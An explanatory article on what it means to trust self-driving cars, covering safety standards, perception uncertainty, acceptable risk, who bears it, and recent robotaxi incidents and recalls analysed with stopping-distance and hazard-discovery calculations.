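# Trust in self-driving cars: what they know, how much risk is acceptable, and who bears the burden of safety

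## What it means to trust a self-driving car

A self-driving car does all the driving within set conditions, with no human watching the road. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that perceive, decide and steer. The public encounters these cars mainly as taxis. In an ordinary case, a driverless taxi with one passenger in the back seat approaches a crossing. A pedestrian stands at the kerb looking at her phone, and she may step out or wait.

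Whether these two people can trust the car depends on three separate things. The first is what the car knows, meaning whether its sensors have detected the pedestrian and whether its software has a usable estimate of what she will do next. ("Knows" does not imply a mind here.) The second is how much risk remains. Even a system that tracks nearly every pedestrian will sometimes misjudge one, and somebody has to decide how often is too often. The third is who bears that risk. If the developer tunes the car to brake gently, the passenger gets a smoother ride and the driver behind is less likely to hit the taxi, but the pedestrian has a smaller safety margin. The choice between gentle and hard braking might change who is injured without changing the number of injuries.

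Meetings like this one are now routine in some cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in November, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run services. Baidu's Apollo Go passed 20 million rides in February 2026, and the International Energy Agency puts the world's fleet at about 8,000 vehicles, according to Dnews' Greek news report *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*.

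### Which cars, and under what conditions

Far more cars on the road only assist a driver. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation by level. At level 2, the car accelerates, brakes and steers while the driver supervises constantly. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had level 2 systems, according to the same Dnews report. At level 3, the car takes over the driving under certain conditions. Driverless taxis operate at level 4, where the car drives without human intervention within set areas and conditions.

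If a level 2 system misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the person at the wheel can still brake, whereas a driverless taxi has nobody to do so. The safety record of a level 2 car therefore reflects both the car and its driver. When Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* noted that the company had not made clear whether the figure included supervised driving. The figure is hard to use without that detail, because supervisors may have prevented some crashes that would otherwise have counted against the software.

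A level 4 car is also limited to the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developer designed the system. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Trusting a self-driving car therefore always means trusting it under particular conditions. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that the company's taxis, including more than 1,000 in Los Angeles, could still drive on surface streets.

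Defining the conditions in which a self-driving car can operate is easier than keeping the car within them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, points out that older safety engineering could rely on a human operator to respect the limits, such as a pilot who declines to fly in extreme weather. A driverless car has to do this for itself. It may need to refuse a trip, and it needs a tolerable response to torrential rain on a day with a sunny forecast. The paper's example was hypothetical, but in May 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled vehicles.

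### Felt trust, warranted trust and the company's word

Warranted trust in a self-driving car is reliance that the available evidence about the car justifies, whatever anyone feels about it. Riders can easily feel safe in a dangerous car or nervous in a safe one, because their feelings depend mainly on their experience of riding. A Waymo manager told an audience in San Antonio that adoption over the next decade will depend largely on "trust and experience". This is a plausible forecast of behaviour, but personal experience is close to useless for finding out whether the cars are safe.

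A thousand rides would leave most customers as confident in a self-driving car as in one with half its collision rate. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor, and its rides averaged 4.25 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A customer who took a thousand such rides would cover 4,250 miles. If collisions fall evenly across the miles, about 39 in 40 of these customers would never experience one, and 19 in 20 still wouldn't if the collision rate doubled.

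Fear can be better founded. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May 2026 with police in pursuit. He told his fiancée that they were going to die. In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed several times to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Slade's alarm matched a real defect, though only the other incidents showed that there was a pattern. Feeling trust can also change how people behave, since a pedestrian who believes that driverless taxis always stop may step out sooner.

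Neither passengers nor pedestrians can inspect a self-driving car's software, so they must rely mostly on the company's word. In *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, proposes asking whether the company behind the technology is worthy of trust, rather than whether the public trusts the technology. He argues that companies drive automated vehicles, acting through human and machine agents, and that a technology is only as safe as the company that supervises it over its whole life. Before deployment, when there is no long record to judge, he considers a vehicle safe enough if there is reasonable confidence that its developer deserves trust. Such a developer explains why it believes the product is reasonably safe, is candid about limits and failures, and remedies the harm when the product fails. Smith counts exaggerated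 claims, misrepresented evidence and forced confidential settlements as breaches of trust.

This approach is practical because outsiders can often catch a company exaggerating long before they could measure a crash rate. A company's good conduct gives people a reason to believe what it reports, but a candid company can still be wrong about its car, so people also need evidence about the car itself. Waymo took its taxis off freeways in May 2026, recalled the software and went back at the end of July, which is roughly the conduct Smith asks for. In November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101.

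### What engineers mean by "safe"

In everyday speech, a safe place is one without danger. Engineers mean something weaker, and the difference causes trouble when they talk to the public or to legislators. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, under which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, under which a sufficiently low risk is. A moving car can be safe only in the relative sense. A taxi that crawled past every kerb in case someone stepped out would protect pedestrians but be of little use, and it would still carry some risk because its developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road.

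ISO 26262, the international standard on failures in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, uses the relative notion and defines safety through a chain of other terms. Suppose that the taxi's brake controller fails near the crossing. This is malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure, or unintended behaviour, relative to the design intent. It creates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, where harm is physical injury or damage to persons. A hazard combined with a particular situation, such as a pedestrian in the road ahead, is a hazardous event. Severity is an estimate of how badly people could be hurt in that event, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

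Nolte and colleagues break the probability down further into how often the source of the hazard occurs, how much time the car spends in places where the hazard could hurt someone, and the chance that somebody or something brings the event under control. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 likewise rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability to decide how much protection it needs. Controllability has an obvious meaning when a car has a driver, but Koopman and Widen call it potentially problematic when there is none. At the crossing, for example, if the taxi's backup systems do not stop it, control over the event depends on the pedestrian's ability to jump back.

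A self-driving car can be dangerous even when its brakes and every other component work. For example, its software may fail to recognize a pedestrian in a yellow jacket because the developer's training images included too few people in yellow. ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, covers such cases. It keeps the definitions of risk and safety from ISO 26262 and adds hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies", where the system works as designed but the design is inadequate. The specification may lack a requirement for a situation that occurs on real streets. Technical performance may also fall short, as when a radar pulse returns no echo or a parked van hides a pedestrian until she is two steps into the road. An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition, such as the yellow jacket, leads to dangerous behaviour.

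UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, bases safety on the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the risks from individual hazards. In the usual practice under ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen describe it, engineers assess hazards one at a time and declare the system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks, so two hundred hazards could each pass even though their combined risk was unacceptable. UL 4600 also counts more kinds of loss, including damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. Under UL 4600, the car is safe if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable as defined in the safety case, which is the developer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. This gives the developer a good deal of latitude, because it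 defines what "safe" means as well as having to show that the car is safe.

### A moral word in an engineering definition

Nothing in this chain specifies when an engineer can stop making the car safer. Engineers can use tests and statistics to estimate how often the taxi will hit someone at a crossing, and how badly. Under ISO 26262, whether that frequency is unreasonable depends on society's valid moral concepts, but the definition does not identify whose concepts those are or how anyone would establish that they are valid. The word "acceptable" in UL 4600 moves the judgement into the safety case, where a critic can at least read it and object.

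Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 systems, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers level 4, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Applying this test is partly a matter of measurement, but the choice of a careful driver as the benchmark, rather than an average one who is sometimes tired or drunk, reflects a view about what the public is owed. The "overall level" also combines the passenger's risk with the pedestrian's, as does positive risk balance, the requirement that self-driving cars cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace.

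A favourable injury count may not be enough to show that a self-driving car is safe. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that cars that roll through stop signs at apparently empty junctions have fewer rear-end collisions, which makes the practice safer on balance. They expect that people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the manufacturer would have automated a breach of traffic law. US regulators have dealt with a real system programmed to roll through stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour, and the result was a safety recall. Based on examples like this, Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one.

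### Who faces the risk, and who agreed to it

Passengers in a self-driving car face risk, as do people in other vehicles and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, who have no vehicle body to protect them. Road crews face it too, and California's order against Waymo specifically mentioned construction workers. For emergency crews, a stationary car can be as much of a problem as a moving one. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, who add that none definitively led to harm. A taxi that stops in its lane because it cannot resolve a situation has avoided a collision, but it may also have blocked an ambulance, putting a patient at risk who is nowhere near the car.

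The passenger is the only one of these people who has agreed to anything, by opening an app and getting in. Even this consent sometimes comes through someone else, since Waymo accepts riders aged 13 to 17 in several cities through accounts linked to a parent's or guardian's. The cars also do much of their driving without a passenger. Hubbard found that no rider was aboard for 47.9 per cent of the 33.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. On those miles, about 16 million in all, the only people the cars could have injured were outside them.

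Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. Legislatures permit driving on everybody's behalf, and they have also permitted driverless cars, in Texas since 2017. How far this counts as consent depends on who gets a say and what they can find out. Luiza Hatlestad, who campaigns on transport for a San Diego climate group, thinks that residents get too little say and too little information. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that San Diego's transit board voted to oppose Waymo expanding without local oversight. It also reports that the company has redacted where its cars stop away from the kerb, and for how long, from the data it must file with the state.

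## What the car must know while it drives

To get past the crossing safely, the driverless taxi's software has to establish what is around the car, where each thing is and what it will do next. It also has to work out which traffic rule applies, what the sensors cannot see, and whether the car is still within its operational design domain. A mistake about any of these can hurt someone even when the rest is right. For example, the taxi could measure the pedestrian's position to the centimetre and still hit her because its software wrongly predicted that she would wait.

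### From sensor readings to a prediction

Most self-driving cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software trained on labelled examples turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Every sensor has weaknesses. In *A systematic review of safety-critical scenarios*, Deshmukh, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 47 hazardous scenarios between automated vehicles and vulnerable road users from 39 papers. They report that radar works poorly on pedestrians who are standing still, and that some driver-assistance systems have treated images shown for a split second as real objects. Such errors can cause a car to hit a pedestrian it failed to detect, or to brake hard with traffic close behind because it detected one who wasn't there.

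Position estimates are never exact either. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first level 3 system. One example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and estimate her distance to within a metre. They write that no current perception system can do this every time, and that intensive testing will always find violations.

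To predict what an object will do, the software extrapolates from its type, its recent movement and the layout of the road. People often do something else. A cyclist may stand on the pedals to accelerate, or a pedestrian may wait in the middle of the road to let the car go first. In one of the scenarios that Deshmukh and colleagues collected, an automated vehicle hit a bus because it wrongly predicted that the bus driver would give way. Earlier mistakes also carry over into predictions. If the software keeps reclassifying an object, it may never build up a usable track of its movement, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

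### Rules, hidden spaces and the limits of the design

The software determines which rule applies from stored maps and from the signs, signals and lane markings its cameras detect. Temporary changes put the two in conflict, and signals can be hard to read. When a video appeared to show a Waymo running a red light in Dallas in May 2026, the company replied that the light "was heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

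Knowing a rule is not always enough for a car to follow it. In July 2026 Waymo gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, two reasons for its construction-zone recall. A car might fail to recognise a freeway construction zone, or it might enter one because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Better detection would fix only the first problem. A rule can also stay in force after the signal for it has ended. If a police officer stops a car, then lowers her arm and turns away, the car still has to wait. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

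The car needs to treat hidden spaces separately from empty ones, because a lack of sensor readings can mean either that a piece of road is empty or that no signal reached it. Of the 13 scenarios that Deshmukh and colleagues attributed to the environment, 10 involved something blocking the view, such as the corner of a building, an oncoming vehicle or a pile of snow.

A car can check whether it is within its design limits by comparing its location with a map and the weather with a threshold, but only for conditions that somebody thought to specify. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a pothole at full speed. If the specification leaves out bad road surfaces, the car has not malfunctioned under ISO 26262.

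### Chance and missing knowledge

More information would close only some of these gaps. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or noise in the sensors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who appears unpredictably in the lane. Collecting more data does not make her any less likely to appear. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more evidence can supply. For example, a car that calculates its speed from how fast its wheels turn needs to know their diameter. Its estimate of the diameter is rough just after it starts and improves with each measurement.

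A parked van involves both kinds of uncertainty. The car could find out whether a child is standing behind the van by looking from a better angle, so that uncertainty is epistemic. Whether the child will run out in the next second is largely chance as far as the car is concerned. Probability theory can handle both kinds in one estimate of risk, so Werling and colleagues consider the distinction helpful but not crucial. The distinction matters more when the car has to act, because it can move sideways to see behind the van but can only allow for chance by keeping a margin.

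In a worked example, Werling and colleagues combine a camera, a lidar and a radar so that the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Even a sensor with no misses might fail next time, so the method adds one to each count and estimates the failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. These fractions express the epistemic part, and whether a sensor fails in a particular encounter is the aleatoric part. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If they fail independently of each other, the probability of this is

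p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one encounter in 91,000. Engineers who tested the car as a whole, without looking at its parts, would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

The saving depends on the three sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the sensors work in different ways, but heavy spray could still affect all three. If two sensors failed together in one encounter in 10,000, the real failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case.

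### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A neural network that classifies objects usually gives each object a score for every type it has learned. The scores add up to one and show how well each type fits compared with the others. If an object fits none of the types, such as a person in a carnival costume, the scores still have to add up to one, and most of the total may go to "vegetation". Ordinary training does not teach the network to indicate uncertainty about things that were not in the training images.

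Developers can test whether the scores are well calibrated. A network is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the objects it labels "pedestrian" with 90 per cent confidence are pedestrians. Many networks are overconfident, and developers can correct them after training by rescaling the scores against examples with known answers. However, calibration is an average. Suppose a network labels 10,000 objects with 99 per cent confidence and gets 100 of them wrong. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, even if all 100 were people pushing bicycles. Such errors can also be more common for some groups of pedestrians than for others.

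Another check is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks separately and compares their answers. The networks tend to agree in situations that the training images covered well, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The car has to run every network on every image, which multiplies the computation. Networks trained on the same images also have the same gaps, so they may all give the same wrong answer, such as "vegetation".

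Some methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, for example by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Someone then has to set the threshold for how unfamiliar an image must be before the detector flags it. If the detector wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000 and processes ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, and a taxi that stopped for each one would itself be a hazard. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more strange objects through.

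Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a network needs a richer way to represent ignorance than a single set of probabilities. Their preferred methods give a range of probabilities, or assign probability to groups of answers such as "pedestrian or cyclist". The group compared a conventional network with one of its own on photographs chosen to fool image classifiers. The conventional network was highly confident in its wrong answers, and the group's was less so. The group's methods also recognised unfamiliar images better than ensembles did. These results are encouraging, but they come from advocates of the methods and from still photographs. In one test the familiar images were small pictures of animals and vehicles and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers, which are much easier to tell apart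 than it is to recognise at dusk that a shape by the road belongs to no known type.

Better networks would solve only part of the problem. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) distinguish between learned software and the open world as sources of uncertainty. Learned software is hard to inspect, and a slight change in its input can change its output greatly. But the open world would also be a problem for a program with hand-written rules, because it would have no rule for the carnival costume.

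### Does it help to tell the planner?

Uncertainty estimates are useful only if the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's speed and path, uses them well. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulator in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* A learning program had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible without a collision, behind cars that occasionally braked. It could only accelerate or brake. Its input was a simplified overhead map of the road, from which the experimenters sometimes deleted other cars.

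The experimenters trained three versions of the driver. The first learned with a correct map, and when the experimenters later deleted the car directly in front from the map, it hit that car every time. The second learned with deletions but without warning of them. It became cautious in general, braking more and keeping a longer gap, and when a car in front was missing from the map, it either crashed or waited until time ran out. The third received a signal identifying the exact kind of deletion. It kept its distance when a car in front might be missing and closed the gap when only the car behind might be. Overall, it braked less and followed more closely than the second version.

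Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed driver adapts better to changes in its perception. It does adapt, but their experiment hardly shows that it drives better. In the test that mixed all the conditions, it completed only a third of its runs and travelled slightly less far than the unwarned driver. It also had perfect information about what it could not see, whereas a real car's planner would have to act on uncertainty estimates that can be wrong.

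### A child behind a parked car

A car can make allowance for a hidden space without any estimate from a network, because the physics of braking is well known. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked car. The taxi travels some distance before its brakes bite and a further distance while they slow it down. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking deceleration. With an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the taxi needs about 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 12.3 metres from 25 mph. If the child appears 6.4 metres ahead, a taxi at 17 mph stops just in time. At 25 mph it is still doing about 20 mph when it reaches her, because it has spent more than half of the distance on the delay.

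A car should therefore slow down near spaces it can't see into. To stop for anyone who appears 3 metres ahead, it has to keep to about 10 mph, and slower still in the rain. Passing parked vehicles a metre further out also helps, because a child running at 3 metres a second then takes a third of a second longer to reach the car's path. No moving car can stop in time for a child who appears right in front of the bumper, but a slower car stops in a shorter distance and hits people less hard.

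Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Near an elementary school, a 9-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her near its front right headlight, causing minor injuries. She had come from its left, so she had almost cleared its path. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but about 40 feet earlier the car had been in a 15 mph zone.

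The preliminary findings give no speed of impact. Waymo stated that its car "immediately detected" the girl and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Braking from 17 mph to 6 takes more distance than braking equally hard from 15 mph to a standstill, because 17² − 6² is 253 and 15² is only 225. So if Waymo's figure is right, a car going 15 mph would have stopped short of the girl had she come into view at the same distance, whatever the delay and braking, as long as they were the same in both cases. This conclusion fails only if the car actually hit her at more than 8 or 9 mph. At the legal 25 mph, with the delay and braking assumed above, the car would have hit her at about 21 mph.

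Waymo defended its system with a model in which a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If "the same situation" includes an approach at 17 mph, the model compares only reactions after the girl appeared, not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, according to the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the case. In Waymo's favour, its cars keep to the speed limit when many people driving past schools do not, as an academic named Riggs pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

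### What the car may assume about other people

A car that allowed for everything physically possible could not drive, since any pedestrian might leap off the kerb and any oncoming driver might swerve. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, limits what a car must allow for. It turns a few common-sense rules into mathematics. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it should take care where it cannot see. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

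For a car that follows another, RSS gives the smallest safe gap as

d = v·t + ½·g·t² + (v + g·t)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and t is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits. The car behind accelerates at g while it is responding, then brakes at only b. The car in front brakes at B, the hardest braking that RSS requires the car behind to allow for. If both cars are travelling at 30 mph, t is 0.3 seconds, and g, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be 17.4 metres. If the developer assumes that the car in front will never brake harder than 6, the gap falls to 13.7 metres, and the car behind may not stop in time if the car in front brakes at 8.

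IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model needs, such as how hard a vehicle may brake and how fast a pedestrian may move. It does not set the numbers, which leaves room for judgement about places and times. A developer could fairly assume that nobody will run out from behind a lorry on a motorway at midnight, but a child darting between queueing cars outside a school at half past eight in the morning is foreseeable, even if the speed limit has just gone up.

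RSS makes these choices explicit, so that a regulator can dispute them. It has two weaknesses. Its guarantee holds only if the car has detected the other road users and measured them correctly, and problems often arise at that stage. It is also partly a theory of blame, so a car can follow the rules and still injure someone, such as a child who runs into its path faster than the speed assumed in the model.

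### A wrong answer in Austin

When the software detects uncertainty, it can request help from a person. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote assistants, who look at the situation from an office and answer without steering the car. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), another set of preliminary NTSB findings, describes an exchange in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 in which this process failed.

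A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on roads without a central divider, like this one. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and nobody was hurt.

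The car had behaved well until the answer arrived, since it had stopped and detected its own uncertainty. The weakness was that a single answer could set it moving again. Waiting would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while moving could have killed a child. An answer that lets the car go should therefore need stronger support than one that keeps it waiting, for instance a second assistant's agreement when the car's own cameras suggest flashing lights. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The car should not ignore every "No", however, because it would then get stuck behind parked buses, and remote assistance exists partly to free cars that have stopped for no good reason.

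Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, and NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Into the water

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars could detect flooded roads but did not handle them. On 4 April someone had to pull an empty Waymo out of high water at a junction in San Antonio. On 20 April another empty car drove into a flooded road there, and Salado Creek carried it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

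NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which, on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The San Antonio car entered the water at reduced speed, on a road with a 40 mph limit. So the system had some evidence of danger, but it only slowed the car down. Slowing down is a good response to many doubts, such as whether a shape ahead is a pedestrian or a shadow, because it shortens the stopping distance and loses little time if the road is clear. It doesn't work for deep water, because a car that enters slowly still ends up in the water. Driving closer may not show in time how deep the water is, since a camera sees only the surface.

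By the evening of 20 April Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, while it worked on a permanent remedy. These changes moved part of the judgement from the car to the company, which can keep cars away from low-lying roads before the rain arrives. The changes did not work well enough at first. In May two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended its service in six cities, the Dallas Observer reported. In Austin the car had detected that it needed help but received a bad answer. In San Antonio the system had detected possible deep water, but it was not designed to stay out in response.

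### When stopping is dangerous

When a car cannot continue, it should reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stopping lowers the risk but does not remove it. The car may be able to stop in its lane, pull over, or carry on slowly to a better place. On the flooded road, stopping short of the water was clearly right for the car, but other drivers were coming up behind in heavy rain. A driver at 40 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet surface needs about 67 metres to stop. If the taxi stops just beyond a bend, the driver behind may not have that much room. The taxi should brake early and gradually, with its hazard lights on, and then leave the lane if it can.

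To pull over safely, a car must detect what is beside and underneath it. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road because it pulled over after a collision instead of staying where it was. After an impact, the car's information about its immediate surroundings is in doubt, so the best fallback is usually the one that relies on it least.

Stopping can be safe for one car but unsafe when many cars in a fleet do it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos blocked the streets and the company had to temporarily suspend service, according to KQED. Because the cars all run the same software, they are likely to get stuck for the same reason at the same time, and dozens of stopped cars can close streets that a single taxi would only obstruct.

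If a road has nowhere good to stop, the decision whether to use it has to come before the car enters. In November 2026, after its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes 11 times in six weeks, Waymo temporarily stopped them from using freeways at all, Rivers reports.

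## What the developer can know before release

Developers have to anticipate hazards such as flooded roads and closed freeway lanes before a car encounters them. Engineers can identify some hazards by analyzing what the car might do wrong and who would get hurt. Simulation, test tracks and supervised driving then reveal situations that the analysis missed. No method can show that developers have found every hazard, and how much that matters depends on whether the remaining hazards are few and fairly common or many and very rare.

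### Hazard analysis

Engineers begin a hazard analysis by listing what the car should do, such as follow its lane or stop for pedestrians, and how each function could fail. They pair each failure with road situations, because late braking that does no harm on an empty street could kill someone at a crossing. They rate each pair by severity, exposure and controllability, and for the serious ones they write a safety goal that the design must meet.

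In their paper on AI and the open world, Nolte and colleagues analyse a case in which a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, and the dangerous behaviour is to follow the lane too fast to stop in time. One possible cause is that the specification omits hidden areas, so the car has no instruction to allow for a person it cannot detect. The remedy is to add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and to require a safe response to people who might be in them. If the car uses a neural network for perception, the training data may also need labels for hidden areas.

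This kind of analysis needs no test miles and puts nobody at risk, but it covers only the situations that someone on the team thinks of. If nobody thinks of deep water, for example, the team will not write a safety goal about it.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that come from inadequate design, includes a scheme for tracking what the team has and has not found. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, describes it as four quadrants, in which a scenario is either known or unknown and either safe or hazardous. If a car's software cannot recognise people in yellow, a child in a yellow raincoat at a crossing is an unknown hazardous scenario until a test reveals the failure. The scenario is then known but still hazardous, and the developer can retrain the network or keep the car off the road in rain. If the retraining works, the scenario becomes known and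 safe.

A developer can list the known hazards and work through them, but can only estimate how much risk the unknown ones carry. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that developers cannot anticipate every rare case, yet ISO 21448 requires them to determine how much the rare cases add to the remaining risk.

A United Nations working party is developing a safety assessment method that combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the developer and monitoring after release. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how developers could draw the test scenarios from shared databases of accident reports, recordings of everyday driving and situations devised by experts. It describes the number of possible scenarios as "virtually infinite", so a database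 can only hold a sample.

A sample can look complete when it isn't. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes whether the scenarios cover everything in the recorded data from whether the data cover the operational design domain. If a year of recordings from San Antonio included no flood, the scenarios could cover everything in the recordings and still include no flooded road.

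Developers can also reduce the risk from unknown hazards without identifying them. For example, slowing down beside parked vehicles helps whether a child, a dog or a loose wheel comes out.

### Ten hazards or a thousand

Suppose a car has 1,000 separate hazards, each occurring once per billion miles on average. Together they cause a dangerous incident about every million miles. A second car has the same total rate from only ten hazards, each occurring once per 10 million miles. The developer tests each car for 10 million miles and then fixes every hazard that has appeared.

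If a hazard occurs once per M miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/M)

For the first car this is about 1 per cent per hazard, and for the second about 63 per cent.

| | 1,000 rare hazards | 10 commoner hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents expected during the test | 10 | 10 |
| Hazards the test reveals | about 10 of 1,000 | about 6 of 10 |
| Fall in the incident rate after the fixes | 1% | 63% |
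| Miles per incident after the fixes | 1.01 million | 2.7 million |

The two test programmes cost the same and produce about ten incidents each, and both teams fix everything they find, but the first team has achieved almost nothing. It would need a billion test miles to get the 63 per cent reduction, which would take seven and a half years at the pace of Waymo's fleet in California in the third quarter of 2026.

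The calculation comes from Koopman (2018), *Software Risk and Autonomy*, which used larger numbers. It compared 100 kinds of surprise with 100,000 kinds, again with one surprise per million miles in total, and assumed a billion test miles. Over that distance, the developer would see each of the 100 kinds about ten times, but would see only 1 per cent of the 100,000 kinds at all.

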